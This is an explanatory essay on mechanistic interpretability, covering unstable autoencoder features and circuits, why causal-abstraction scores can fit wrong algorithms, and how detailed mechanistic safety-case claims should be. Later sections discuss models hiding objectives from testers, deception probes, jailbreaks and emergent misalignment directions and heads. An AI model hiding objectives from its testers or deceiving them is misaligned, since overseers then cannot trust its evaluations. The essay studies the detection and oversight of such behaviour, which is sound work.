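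Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in another run, but the main directions that one run's unstable features covered as a group also accounted well for the unstable features of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with known features. When they placed 20 features in a two-dimensional plane, autoencoders found the plane but divided it into different features each time. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared almost perfectly.

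The evidence for a shared subspace is weaker in GPT-2 than in that example. By the team's measure, the unstable features effectively span about 60% of the available dimensions. Even a random direction would lie largely within a subspace that big, so runs should agree considerably by chance.

The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older design had fewer than 1% unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In the main design, about 8% were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens, so more data alone does not solve the problem. But most of the stable features disappeared when the team used a GPT-2 with random weights, so they are not just a product of the method.

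### Separating noise from redundancy

If a list of edges changes because of estimation noise, the original list may still be true of the new network, and the search missed some of its edges. If the network has several interchangeable connections, the original list was only one of many valid lists. Both problems make detailed claims look less general than they are, but better measurements will reduce only the noise.

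A control for this is to search every network several times, with fresh prompts and the same settings. Researchers can then compare the average overlap between repeated searches of one network, J_within, with the average overlap between networks, J_between. If the two are equal, the circuits give no evidence that the networks differ. The share of the disagreement that is already present in repeated searches is

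(1 − J_within) / (1 − J_between).

Makou and colleagues' data allow this calculation for different inputs to the same network. In the copying task, the share ranges from 86% to 98%, so nearly all the apparent difference between rare and common words arises without any change of band. In the task with two cues, the share is about 27%, and most of the disagreement reflects a real difference in mechanism. Resampling also can't explain why circuits from different groups of templates barely overlap in GPT-2 small, because the circuits within each group were so similar.

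Neither figure applies directly to comparisons between models. For example, Rojas Nunez and colleagues compared circuits before and after fine-tuning, and that comparison still needs its own baseline from repeated searches of the original model. To compare separately trained networks, researchers would first have to match heads by what they do.

To separate noise from redundancy, researchers can repeat the searches with more prompts and, where compute allows, measure the effects of edges exactly. Any disagreement between circuits that this removes was noise. If equally faithful circuits still differ, the network probably has interchangeable connections, which researchers can check by ablating one set and seeing whether the other still performs the task. Makou and colleagues regard their results as direct evidence that searches are unstable and that several circuits can be equally good, but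 not yet as evidence of independent routes within the network.

High-level descriptions need the same control. A researcher who finds the same three-step algorithm in two models should also check how often repeating the analysis on one model finds it, and whether the analysis could have found anything else.

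## Can a high-level description fit a network that does not work that way?

A high-level description could pass its test in many networks because they all work that way, or because almost any network would pass. The second possibility is a particular concern for claims about algorithms. Whether head 9.6 moves names depends only on what the head does, but a claim about an algorithm also depends on an alignment map, which the researcher has some freedom to choose. If a suitable map exists for nearly every network, a high IIA in a new network is weak evidence that it uses the same algorithm.

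### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

Some researchers first find a circuit and then interpret its parts. To follow this approach, the team ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR without error. The team then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

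Other researchers write down an algorithm and then search the network for it, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). The team tried two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons. In this network, a perfect score was therefore not enough to identify a single algorithm or its location.

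The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers but did not remove the problem. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

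These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. One of the team's example circuits contains a neuron whose activation is low when both inputs are 1, medium when both are 0, and high when they differ. If a researcher draws the line between low and medium, the neuron stands for "the inputs are not both 1". If the line is between medium and high, it stands for "the inputs differ", which is already the answer. Both readings are true of the neuron, but they merge its three levels differently.

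Other disagreements are harder to dismiss. Two earlier neurons stand for "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". With the lower line, the same neuron could be combining them with an OR gate, or copying the first and ignoring the second. These operations give different results only if the second statement is true and the first is false, which can't happen, so ordinary inputs can't show which one the neuron computes.

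Méloux, Portet and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. But rival descriptions of a neural network may agree only on the cases tested so far. If so, the choice between them affects predictions for new inputs.

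### A proof that any algorithm can fit

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let alignment maps be arbitrarily complex as long as they are reversible, meaning that each state of a layer has its own description and can be recovered from it. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves that task, provided the interventions use values that come from real inputs.

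| Assumption | What it requires | Is it plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number all the possible inputs | Yes, for text and digital images |
| No lost information | Different inputs give different activations in every layer | Almost certainly true of transformers with random weights, apart from rounding |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output | It can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs |
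| Enough room | The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task | Usually, since researchers seldom analyse networks that fail |

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The map recodes the layer's states so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state, and therefore the values of all the algorithm's variables. Swapping one coordinate between two inputs then creates a combination that usually matches no ordinary input. The map can convert this combination back into any unused activations, so the proof uses ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

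### How an alignment map can do the computing

An invented example shows the problem. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "differ" or "same". One of its layers holds both the finished answer (1 for "differ", 0 for "same") and a serial number for the input (0 for 00, 1 for 01, 2 for 10 and 3 for 11). Later layers use only the answer.

A researcher claims that this layer stores the first input, and that later layers compare it with the second. The test uses 00 as the base and takes the first input from the source 11. The algorithm now compares 1 with 0, so it predicts "differ". But the network outputs "same" whether the researcher patches in the source's answer or its serial number. The claim fails because the network has already finished comparing the inputs by this layer.

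A complex map can rescue the claim:

1. The map converts each ordinary state into two copies of its serial number, so 00 becomes (0, 0) and 11 becomes (3, 3).
2. The researcher lets the first copy stand for the first input, which is 0 for serial numbers 0 and 1, and 1 for serial numbers 2 and 3.
3. Swapping the first copy from 11 into 00 gives (3, 0), which no ordinary input produces.
4. The map has to convert (3, 0) back into a state of the layer. The researcher chooses an unused one, with the answer 1 and the new serial number 22.
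5. Later layers read the 1, and the network outputs "differ", as the algorithm predicts.

The researcher can look up the algorithm's answer for each of the 12 mixed pairs, such as (3, 0), and write it into the map. IIA is then 1, even though the map makes the comparison and the network only reads out the result.

### Untrained language models can pass

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps and measured IIA on held-out examples.

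In the matching-pairs task, the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the third layer of a trained network much worse than earlier layers. With non-linear maps, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly, so a conclusion about where the network stores a variable can depend on the type of map. The most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% even in a network with random weights.

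The indirect-object experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The high-level algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to") or ABBA ("Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to"). IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size, although these models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training.

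Even complex maps did not fit one algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested on the matching-pairs task. The algorithm copies the first item before computing the answer, and its IIA stayed around 50% whichever type of map they used. They suspect their map was too small, since the network does seem to store the item's identity.

### A wrong description with a simple map

A description can also be wrong when the map is as simple as possible. For example, suppose a network has two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1. It copies the first input to a middle unit, copies the middle unit to the output, and ignores the second input. Someone describes it as copying the second input to the middle unit and from there to the output.

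This description gives the right output for both ordinary inputs and whenever a researcher sets the middle unit to 0 or 1. Each variable stands for a single unit, so no computation is hidden in a complex map. But the description names the wrong cause, and it fails when the two inputs differ. If the first is 1 and the second is 0, the network outputs 1 but the description predicts 0.

Adding the condition "when the two inputs are equal" would keep the description from making false predictions about outputs, but the description would still be wrong about which input the network uses. The problem can also arise when the inputs are not always equal. For any limited set of tests, someone could build a network that matches a description on all of them but not on one further input, for example by adding a part that activates only on that input. Causal abstraction therefore can't guarantee generalisation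 without further assumptions about the network, just as examining some emeralds can't rule out that all emeralds are "grue".

### Allowing only linear maps

DAS avoids the most contrived maps because it swaps activations only along linear directions. Linear maps are preferable because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying activations by weights, so they can easily read information that lies along a direction. The network may never extract a variable that takes an elaborate map to extract.

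Geiger, Harding and Icard note that researchers have found linear representations of many variables in language models, from sentiment to the state of a board game. They know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that has a non-linear representation. However, the studies they cite looked for linear structure and would probably have missed other kinds. The "onion" representations in small recurrent networks show that non-linear representations can occur.

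In Sutter and colleagues' tests on the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps scored close to perfect only when the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the team could not formalise that intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can supply part of the answer.

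Linear maps block the trick with the serial numbers. Swapping the first input from 11 into 00 has to raise the stored answer from 0 to 1, while swapping it from 10 into 01 has to lower the answer from 1 to 0. In both cases the base and source have the same stored answer, and the source has the higher serial number. A swap along one direction would push the answer the same way both times, and swapping the whole state would not change the answer.

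Allowing only linear maps makes it harder for the map to do the computing, but it doesn't make explanations unique, because it can't distinguish between descriptions that agree on every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues swapped only whole neurons, which is stricter than swapping along arbitrary directions, and still found two algorithms with perfect scores. The description that names the wrong input also uses a linear map.

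### Testing the map on new kinds of input

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs that are not in the table. Testing on held-back sentences is not enough to reveal this failure, because the untrained Pythia models scored 100% on them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map had a low IIA on the new names.

When Wu and colleagues changed the prompts, the directions they had found kept working in Alpaca but not in a network with random weights. Researchers could routinely run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, which takes little extra effort. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained model, the score is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

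Failure on new inputs is harder to interpret, because a flexible map trained on too few names might fail on others even if the network does use the variable. Success is evidence for a description only if the inputs could have exposed an error. The description that names the wrong input would pass every test in which the two inputs are equal, but a single test with unequal inputs would refute it.

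### Tying explanation to prediction

Philosophers of mind raised this problem before it became a practical one for neural networks. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, by a loose enough standard, physical systems run computations that nobody would want to attribute to them. David Chalmers responded with a stricter standard, which requires the system's parts to have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard see Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the theorem holds even when the standard includes causal requirements.

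They are still willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map, however contrived, because such a map offers control. It specifies how to intervene on the network to produce each result that the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. A good explanation should help people predict what a system will do on new inputs, on loosely defined tasks and after further training.

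The matching-pairs task illustrates the difference. One system checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. Another stores whether the first pair matches, but computes the final answer from all four items in one step. The second pair matches exactly when the stored first-pair result equals the final answer, so a reversible map can translate the second system into the first system's three-step algorithm. But to intervene on "the first pair matches" in the second system, a researcher has to set the stored result and also rewrite the rule that produces the final answer.

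Suppose a child has learned to do the task with shapes and faces, and now sees arrows. If the child uses the three-step algorithm, telling "up" from "down" should be enough, because the remaining steps are the same. We have less reason to expect success with arrows if the child uses a one-step rule for shapes and faces. The three-step description is useful for prediction only if it matches how the child takes in new items, which a contrived map does not guarantee.

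This is a sensible account of what a good explanation is for, and Huang and colleagues' success in predicting correct answers fits it. But it doesn't give researchers a test they can apply in advance. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks, and say researchers need to know more about how each system learns.

Their account also makes it easy to use circular reasoning about whether high-level descriptions generalise better. If a description counts as a good explanation only when it predicts new cases, good explanations generalise by definition. To avoid this, researchers have to choose both high-level and detailed descriptions using one set of inputs or networks, then count how many of each kind succeed on another set.

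### Which measures detect wrong descriptions?

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether existing measures can tell right descriptions from wrong ones. They chose ten simulated systems for which experts agree on a high-level description. These include particles that follow a gas law, predators and prey, heat spreading through a material, a gene network, electronic circuits and an early microprocessor, the MOS 6502. One is a transformer compiled from a program that ranks the numbers in a list.

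The team built the alignment maps by hand, made wrong versions of each description or system, and compared more than 30 measures. Measures based only on outputs, statistical patterns or the information in the system's states were unreliable. Causal measures did best overall, but they differed from one another on six further tests. Each of these tests contained a subtle error that ordinary observation would miss or that only certain interventions reveal.

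| Measure | Errors detected, out of six |
|---|---|
| IIA | 2 |
| Causal abstraction error, without disturbing omitted parts | 4 |
| Causal abstraction error, full version | 6 |

Causal abstraction error (CAE) is the team's own measure. It averages the gap between the two sides of the equation that defines exact abstraction:

CAE = average over *i* of D[ τ(N with *i*), M with ω(*i*) ].

N is now the detailed system, M is the simple model, and D measures how far apart their states are. As before, τ translates the system's states and ω translates the intervention *i*. The team also tested a version that chooses interventions on the simple model and then finds matching ones in the detailed system. This version also detected all six errors.

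CAE is stricter than IIA in several ways. IIA compares only the final outputs, so it can miss a wrong intermediate value, whereas CAE can also compare the intermediate variables. CAE also intervenes on several variables at once, which can reveal interactions between them. The full version randomly disturbs the parts that the description leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are as irrelevant as the description implies.

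About 30 interventions were enough to detect an error in most of the systems, but rare errors took more. One wrong description of the compiled transformer failed only when the first number in the list was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect this grew in proportion to the length of the list. It takes about 300 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of cases. Testing cannot reveal errors that occur only on inputs researchers never sample.

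These results are good evidence that a wrong description can have a high IIA, but they don't show that CAE would work equally well on language models. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues designed both the measure and the tests, and the only neural network they tested was compiled from an algorithm they already knew. CAE also needs a rule for turning each value of a variable back into activations, which IIA avoids by copying activations from another input. The team acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass, so a map with a low CAE still needs to be tried on new kinds of input.

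## How detailed should a safety claim about a mechanism be?

A description that fails on 1% of inputs may be good enough for a scientific paper but not for deciding whether to release a model. Developers can justify such a decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (a standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence as one kind they can use, alongside others such as behavioural tests.

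How much detail a claim about a mechanism needs depends on what it is used to establish. A safety case may need to show that a mechanism is present, that it is the only one that can produce some behaviour, or that no harmful mechanism exists.

### Presence, only route and absence

Presence is the easiest of these to show, because one good example is enough. A developer who wants to know whether a model has some capability may not need a mechanistic claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests alone can establish this. A description of the mechanism is more useful when the developer wants to rely on the mechanism, for example to monitor it or to predict whether the next version of the model will still have it.

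A developer who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling the mechanism behind it needs to know that no other mechanism can produce it. In GPT-2 small, ablating all three name movers hardly affected the answers because backup heads took over. A coarse claim can sometimes cover every possible mechanism. For example, any transformer that moves a name from one position to another must use attention heads to do it. But the developer can't switch off all attention heads, because the model needs them for other tasks. A list of particular heads is specific enough to act on, but it may be incomplete.

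It is hardest to show that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model that never had it. They conclude that claims of absence need evidence from inside the model, and that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide this evidence on its own.

Coarseness also stops being an advantage when the claim is negative. If a fine claim entails a coarse one, the coarse claim is at least as probable. For the corresponding claims of absence, the order is reversed:

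P(no mechanism of the coarse kind) ≤ P(no mechanism of the fine kind).

A safety case usually needs a claim about the whole model, such as "Nothing in the model helps it deceive its testers." A single exception anywhere would make that claim false, so it is much less certain than a claim about one component, such as "Head 9.6 does not help the model deceive its testers," which is very likely to be true of any given model.

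| Claim | What a coarse description can support | What a fine description can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is present | The model carries out a certain step, and later versions may too | Particular heads or directions carry it out in this model, so developers can monitor them | Whether it works on untested inputs |
| It is the only route | Every route uses a certain kind of part, if the architecture guarantees this | Disabling the listed parts stops the behaviour on the tested inputs | Whether other parts take over elsewhere |
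| No harmful mechanism exists | A search for one kind of mechanism found nothing | Certain parts do not have a certain harmful effect | Whether the search covered every form the mechanism could take |

Seth and Sankarapu cite an encouraging result with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. In realistic tests of concealment, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This supports a claim that deception is present when a probe flags an answer, but gives weaker support to a claim that deception is absent when it doesn't, because other kinds of deception may produce activations that the probe was not trained to recognise.

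### What 300 successful tests can show

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent tests of a safety mechanism and it works every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tests therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 100,000 failures over 10 million uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero.

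For large numbers of tests, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To lower it to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the sample. If the developer drew all 300 tests from short English requests, the bound doesn't apply to long conversations or other languages. Repeated answers to one prompt also don't count as independent tests of new prompts. With nine prompts and no failures, the upper bound is 28%, however many answers the developer collects for each prompt.

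A coarse description can have a high average score and still omit the exception that matters. Suppose a model uses its normal refusal mechanism on 99.9% of dangerous requests, and a second mechanism overrides it on the rest. A description that mentions only the normal mechanism would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests on randomly chosen dangerous requests (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but it would fail on 10,000 of every 10 million such requests.

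A more detailed description may also miss a rare exception, because most searches for circuits rank edges by their average effect. An edge that changes the output by 2 on one prompt in 1,000 has an average effect of 0.002. An edge that changes it by 0.05 on every prompt has an average effect 25 times as large, so the search would rank it higher. More detail helps with rare exceptions only if researchers look at individual prompts or know what kind of exception to search for.

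In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating how close the model came to failing. For each query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model will give a harmful answer, even if it usually refuses, and convert this into a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest score to expect among *n* queries rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

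When one study used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. It also relies on a gradual trend, so it would probably miss a failure triggered by a phrase unlike any of the test queries.

### Arguments for coarse claims and for fine ones

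The main practical argument for coarse claims is that developers update their models often. If a safety case names particular attention heads, someone has to check them again after each update, whereas a claim about function may still hold. The argument is strongest for separately trained models and weaker for fine-tuned copies, which often keep the original heads.

The argument for detailed claims is that they tend to reveal exceptions that a summary misses. For example, "the network removes repeated names" failed as a summary of the indirect-object circuit, and the attention patterns of single heads helped to explain why. An engineer who wants to repair a model also needs to know which weights or activations to change.

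These arguments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different tasks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. In biology, two accounts of how a brain circuit works can both describe real mechanisms, even though a neuron's firing is a basic step in one and is explained by the opening and closing of ion channels in the other.

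Williams and colleagues apply the pluralist view to sparse autoencoders, which divide a model's activations into more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings. On this view, there may be no single correct set of features, and different sets may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs, understanding generalisation or detecting deception. Many researchers instead treat the variation as a sign that they have yet to find the correct set.

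Pluralism is a good reason not to insist on one level of detail for every safety case. But a purpose only narrows down which descriptions are worth considering, and a developer still has to decide whether the chosen description is accurate enough. Safety cases inevitably contain simplifications that are strictly false. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) draw on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin to propose that developers list these simplifications and justify why each is "true enough" for the decision in hand.

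For example, describing refusal as a single switch could be accurate enough for choosing which prompts to test first, but not for claiming that a model can't produce dangerous instructions while the switch is on.

The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that looking for such simplifications led them to change the safety arguments and the system's design. They have not yet tested their proposed way of checking whether a decision-maker understands the result.

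### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) see the level of detail as less important than having the right kind of evidence for the claim. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. Evidence for an answer on one rung does not establish an answer on the rung above. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training.

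| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusal? | Researchers can predict refusal from these activations | The model uses them to refuse |
| Intervention | Does changing them affect how often the model refuses? | They affect refusal under the tested conditions | They are the only refusal mechanism, or will stop new jailbreaks |
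| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model gave in, would different activations have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Let *h* stand for the activations and *y* for whether the model refuses. On the lowest rung, researchers test whether knowing *h* helps to predict refusal, meaning that p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*). On the middle rung, they set the activations to *h′* themselves, which "do" denotes, and compare p(*y* | do(*h* := *h′*)) with p(*y*). On the top rung, they take a single prompt *x*₀ and work out what *y* would have been if the activations had been *h′* instead of *h*.

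Many claims about mechanisms go beyond the evidence. If patching a set of heads makes a model refuse, those heads are sufficient to change its answer in the tested cases. Calling them "the refusal mechanism" implies that the model would not have refused without them and that no other heads could do the same job. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by adding the activations where they are missing and removing them where they are present. This helps show whether the heads are necessary, but researchers still have to rule out other routes separately.

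A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. That estimate depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear wording than of wrong results.

Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state when a result should transfer to new conditions. The theory of transportability, from research on causal inference, sets out when an effect measured in one population will hold in another. It requires researchers to specify which parts of the causal process differ between the two. Suppose a change in activations restores refusal in short English conversations. To expect the same in long conversations, a developer needs some reason to think the later layers will use those activations the same way. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge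 that whether such criteria can predict where an edit to a model will work is still an open question.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, favour a more pragmatic approach: choose test tasks that resemble the final goal and judge a method by its performance on them, whether or not it has found the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about the final goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test task but fail on the goal. This is a fair point about rare failures, for which developers may have no realistic test task. But when developers can test a method directly on the kind of input they care about, the pragmatic approach needs much weaker assumptions.

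Counterfactual claims, the top rung of the causal ladder, may also be easier to test in neural networks than in most sciences. A doctor can't observe the same patient at the same moment with and without a drug, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change a single activation in the second run. It is still difficult to decide what else to hold fixed and what the activation means in terms of a high-level description.

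### Does one direction explain emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment raises all these issues. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, and it starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If one internal direction causes this in every such model, developers could monitor that direction after each round of fine-tuning.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared the features' average activity before and after fine-tuning the model on incorrect advice or insecure code. They then added the direction of each of the 1,000 most promising features to the model's activations to see which produced harmful answers.

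The strongest feature normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it reduced them in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. (The team had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so this was not a fully independent test.)

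The feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the team's behavioural test still scored misalignment at 0%. Harmful answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) made a more general claim about open models. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless answers from the average on harmful ones to get a "misalignment direction". According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Soligo and colleagues also used a direction from one model to reduce harmful answers in another.

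Li and colleagues then tested a wider range of training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, close to the earlier results. But the direction for insecure code had a cosine similarity of only −0.04 with the medical direction and 0.18 with the financial one. The format of the data was part of the reason. In a Qwen model, the direction for the medical advice rewritten as code had a cosine similarity of 0.46 with the direction for the original advice.

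They also removed the directions from the activations of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Harmful and coherent answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

The wrong direction more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, so a developer can't assume that a direction from one fine-tuned model is safe to use on another, even when both come from the same original model. A single test on one model at one layer does not show how often a transferred direction will do harm.

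These results don't necessarily contradict those from GPT-4o. A model's misalignment direction may combine several features, and two directions can share a feature but still be very different. For example, if the shared feature has a weight of 0.3 in each direction and the remaining parts are at right angles, the cosine is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found ten features that could produce harmful answers. Different training datasets activated different mixtures of these features, and insecure code had the most distinctive mixture. But this doesn't explain why removing the wrong direction made matters worse, and the studies used different models.

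### Heads shared by misaligned models

A direction describes what a model represents at some layer, but not which parts of the model produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for those parts in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model's activations along the misalignment direction.

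Heads 18.3, 21.1 and 21.4 were among the top five in all three copies. If each top five were chosen at random, the three lists would have at least one head in common less than once in 1,000 times. But random choice is too weak a baseline, because heads just below layer 23, where the researchers measured the direction, probably tend to score higher in any such ranking.

Next, they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

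| Training data | Harmful answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads contribute to the harmful answers but are not their only cause, since 11% to 23% of the answers were still harmful. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies. On average, the swapped outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of a copy's own outputs, measured by how strongly the model preferred harmful answers that the researchers supplied.

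So a fairly detailed claim about location held across these three copies, and the heads had similar effects. But all three learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions among copies trained that way. The heads may not carry over to a copy trained on insecure code. The replacement and swapping tests also used only nine prompts, and the supplied answers all came from the medical copy.

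In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that the timing of an intervention also matters. Before harmful fine-tuning, he had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a careful one. He used the differences in activations to define a small "persona" subspace. When he removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no such effect.

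Nadaf calls the subspace necessary for broad misalignment. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked learning more generally. Three attempts to remove the broad misalignment by editing the weights after fine-tuning all failed. A safety claim that the subspace is necessary is therefore incomplete unless it includes how and when the subspace is removed. The result also comes from one researcher's work on one model.

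### What a layered claim would contain

Coarse and fine claims fail in different ways, so a safety case could include both and keep them separate. Such a layered claim would have five parts, illustrated below with Haseeb and Tahir's financial-advice model.

| Part | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Certain attention heads make harmful answers more likely | Replacing them reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 12.5% |
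| Present location | Heads 18.3, 19.13, 21.1, 21.4 and 22.3 | The same experiment, with matched random heads as a control |
| Tested range | Nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, in one training run | The description of the experiment |
| Unexplained remainder | The 12.5% of answers that are still harmful, and how the heads have their effect | The 12.5% is a measurement, and the rest is unknown |
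| Changes that require retesting | A new original model, new fine-tuning data or a new kind of prompt | Indirect, from other studies |

If a safety claim states a mechanism's function separately from its location, developers can check each one when the model changes. After fine-tuning, they could first repeat the intervention on the original heads. If it no longer works, they would search for other heads with the same function, and withdraw the claim about function only if they find none. For a separately trained model, they would start with the search. The studies of fine-tuned and separately trained models support this order, though mostly on simple tasks in small models.

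The tested range is the easiest part to supply, but it is harder to say how far a new prompt lies outside it. One possible measure, from Li and colleagues, is the distance between the original model's activations on the prompt and the average activations on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the team averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes a relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. The measure failed for small changes of wording, such as a paraphrase or a random token added at the end. It may therefore help developers choose which topics to test, but they would still need to test each topic in many wordings.

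For the unexplained remainder, Barrett and colleagues similarly propose a register in which decision-makers list what they do not understand and whether it matters. A numerical remainder is more useful than a general admission of uncertainty because a developer can compare it with the number of failures that would be acceptable in the application. However, the 12.5% in the example was measured on nine prompts and could be quite different on others.

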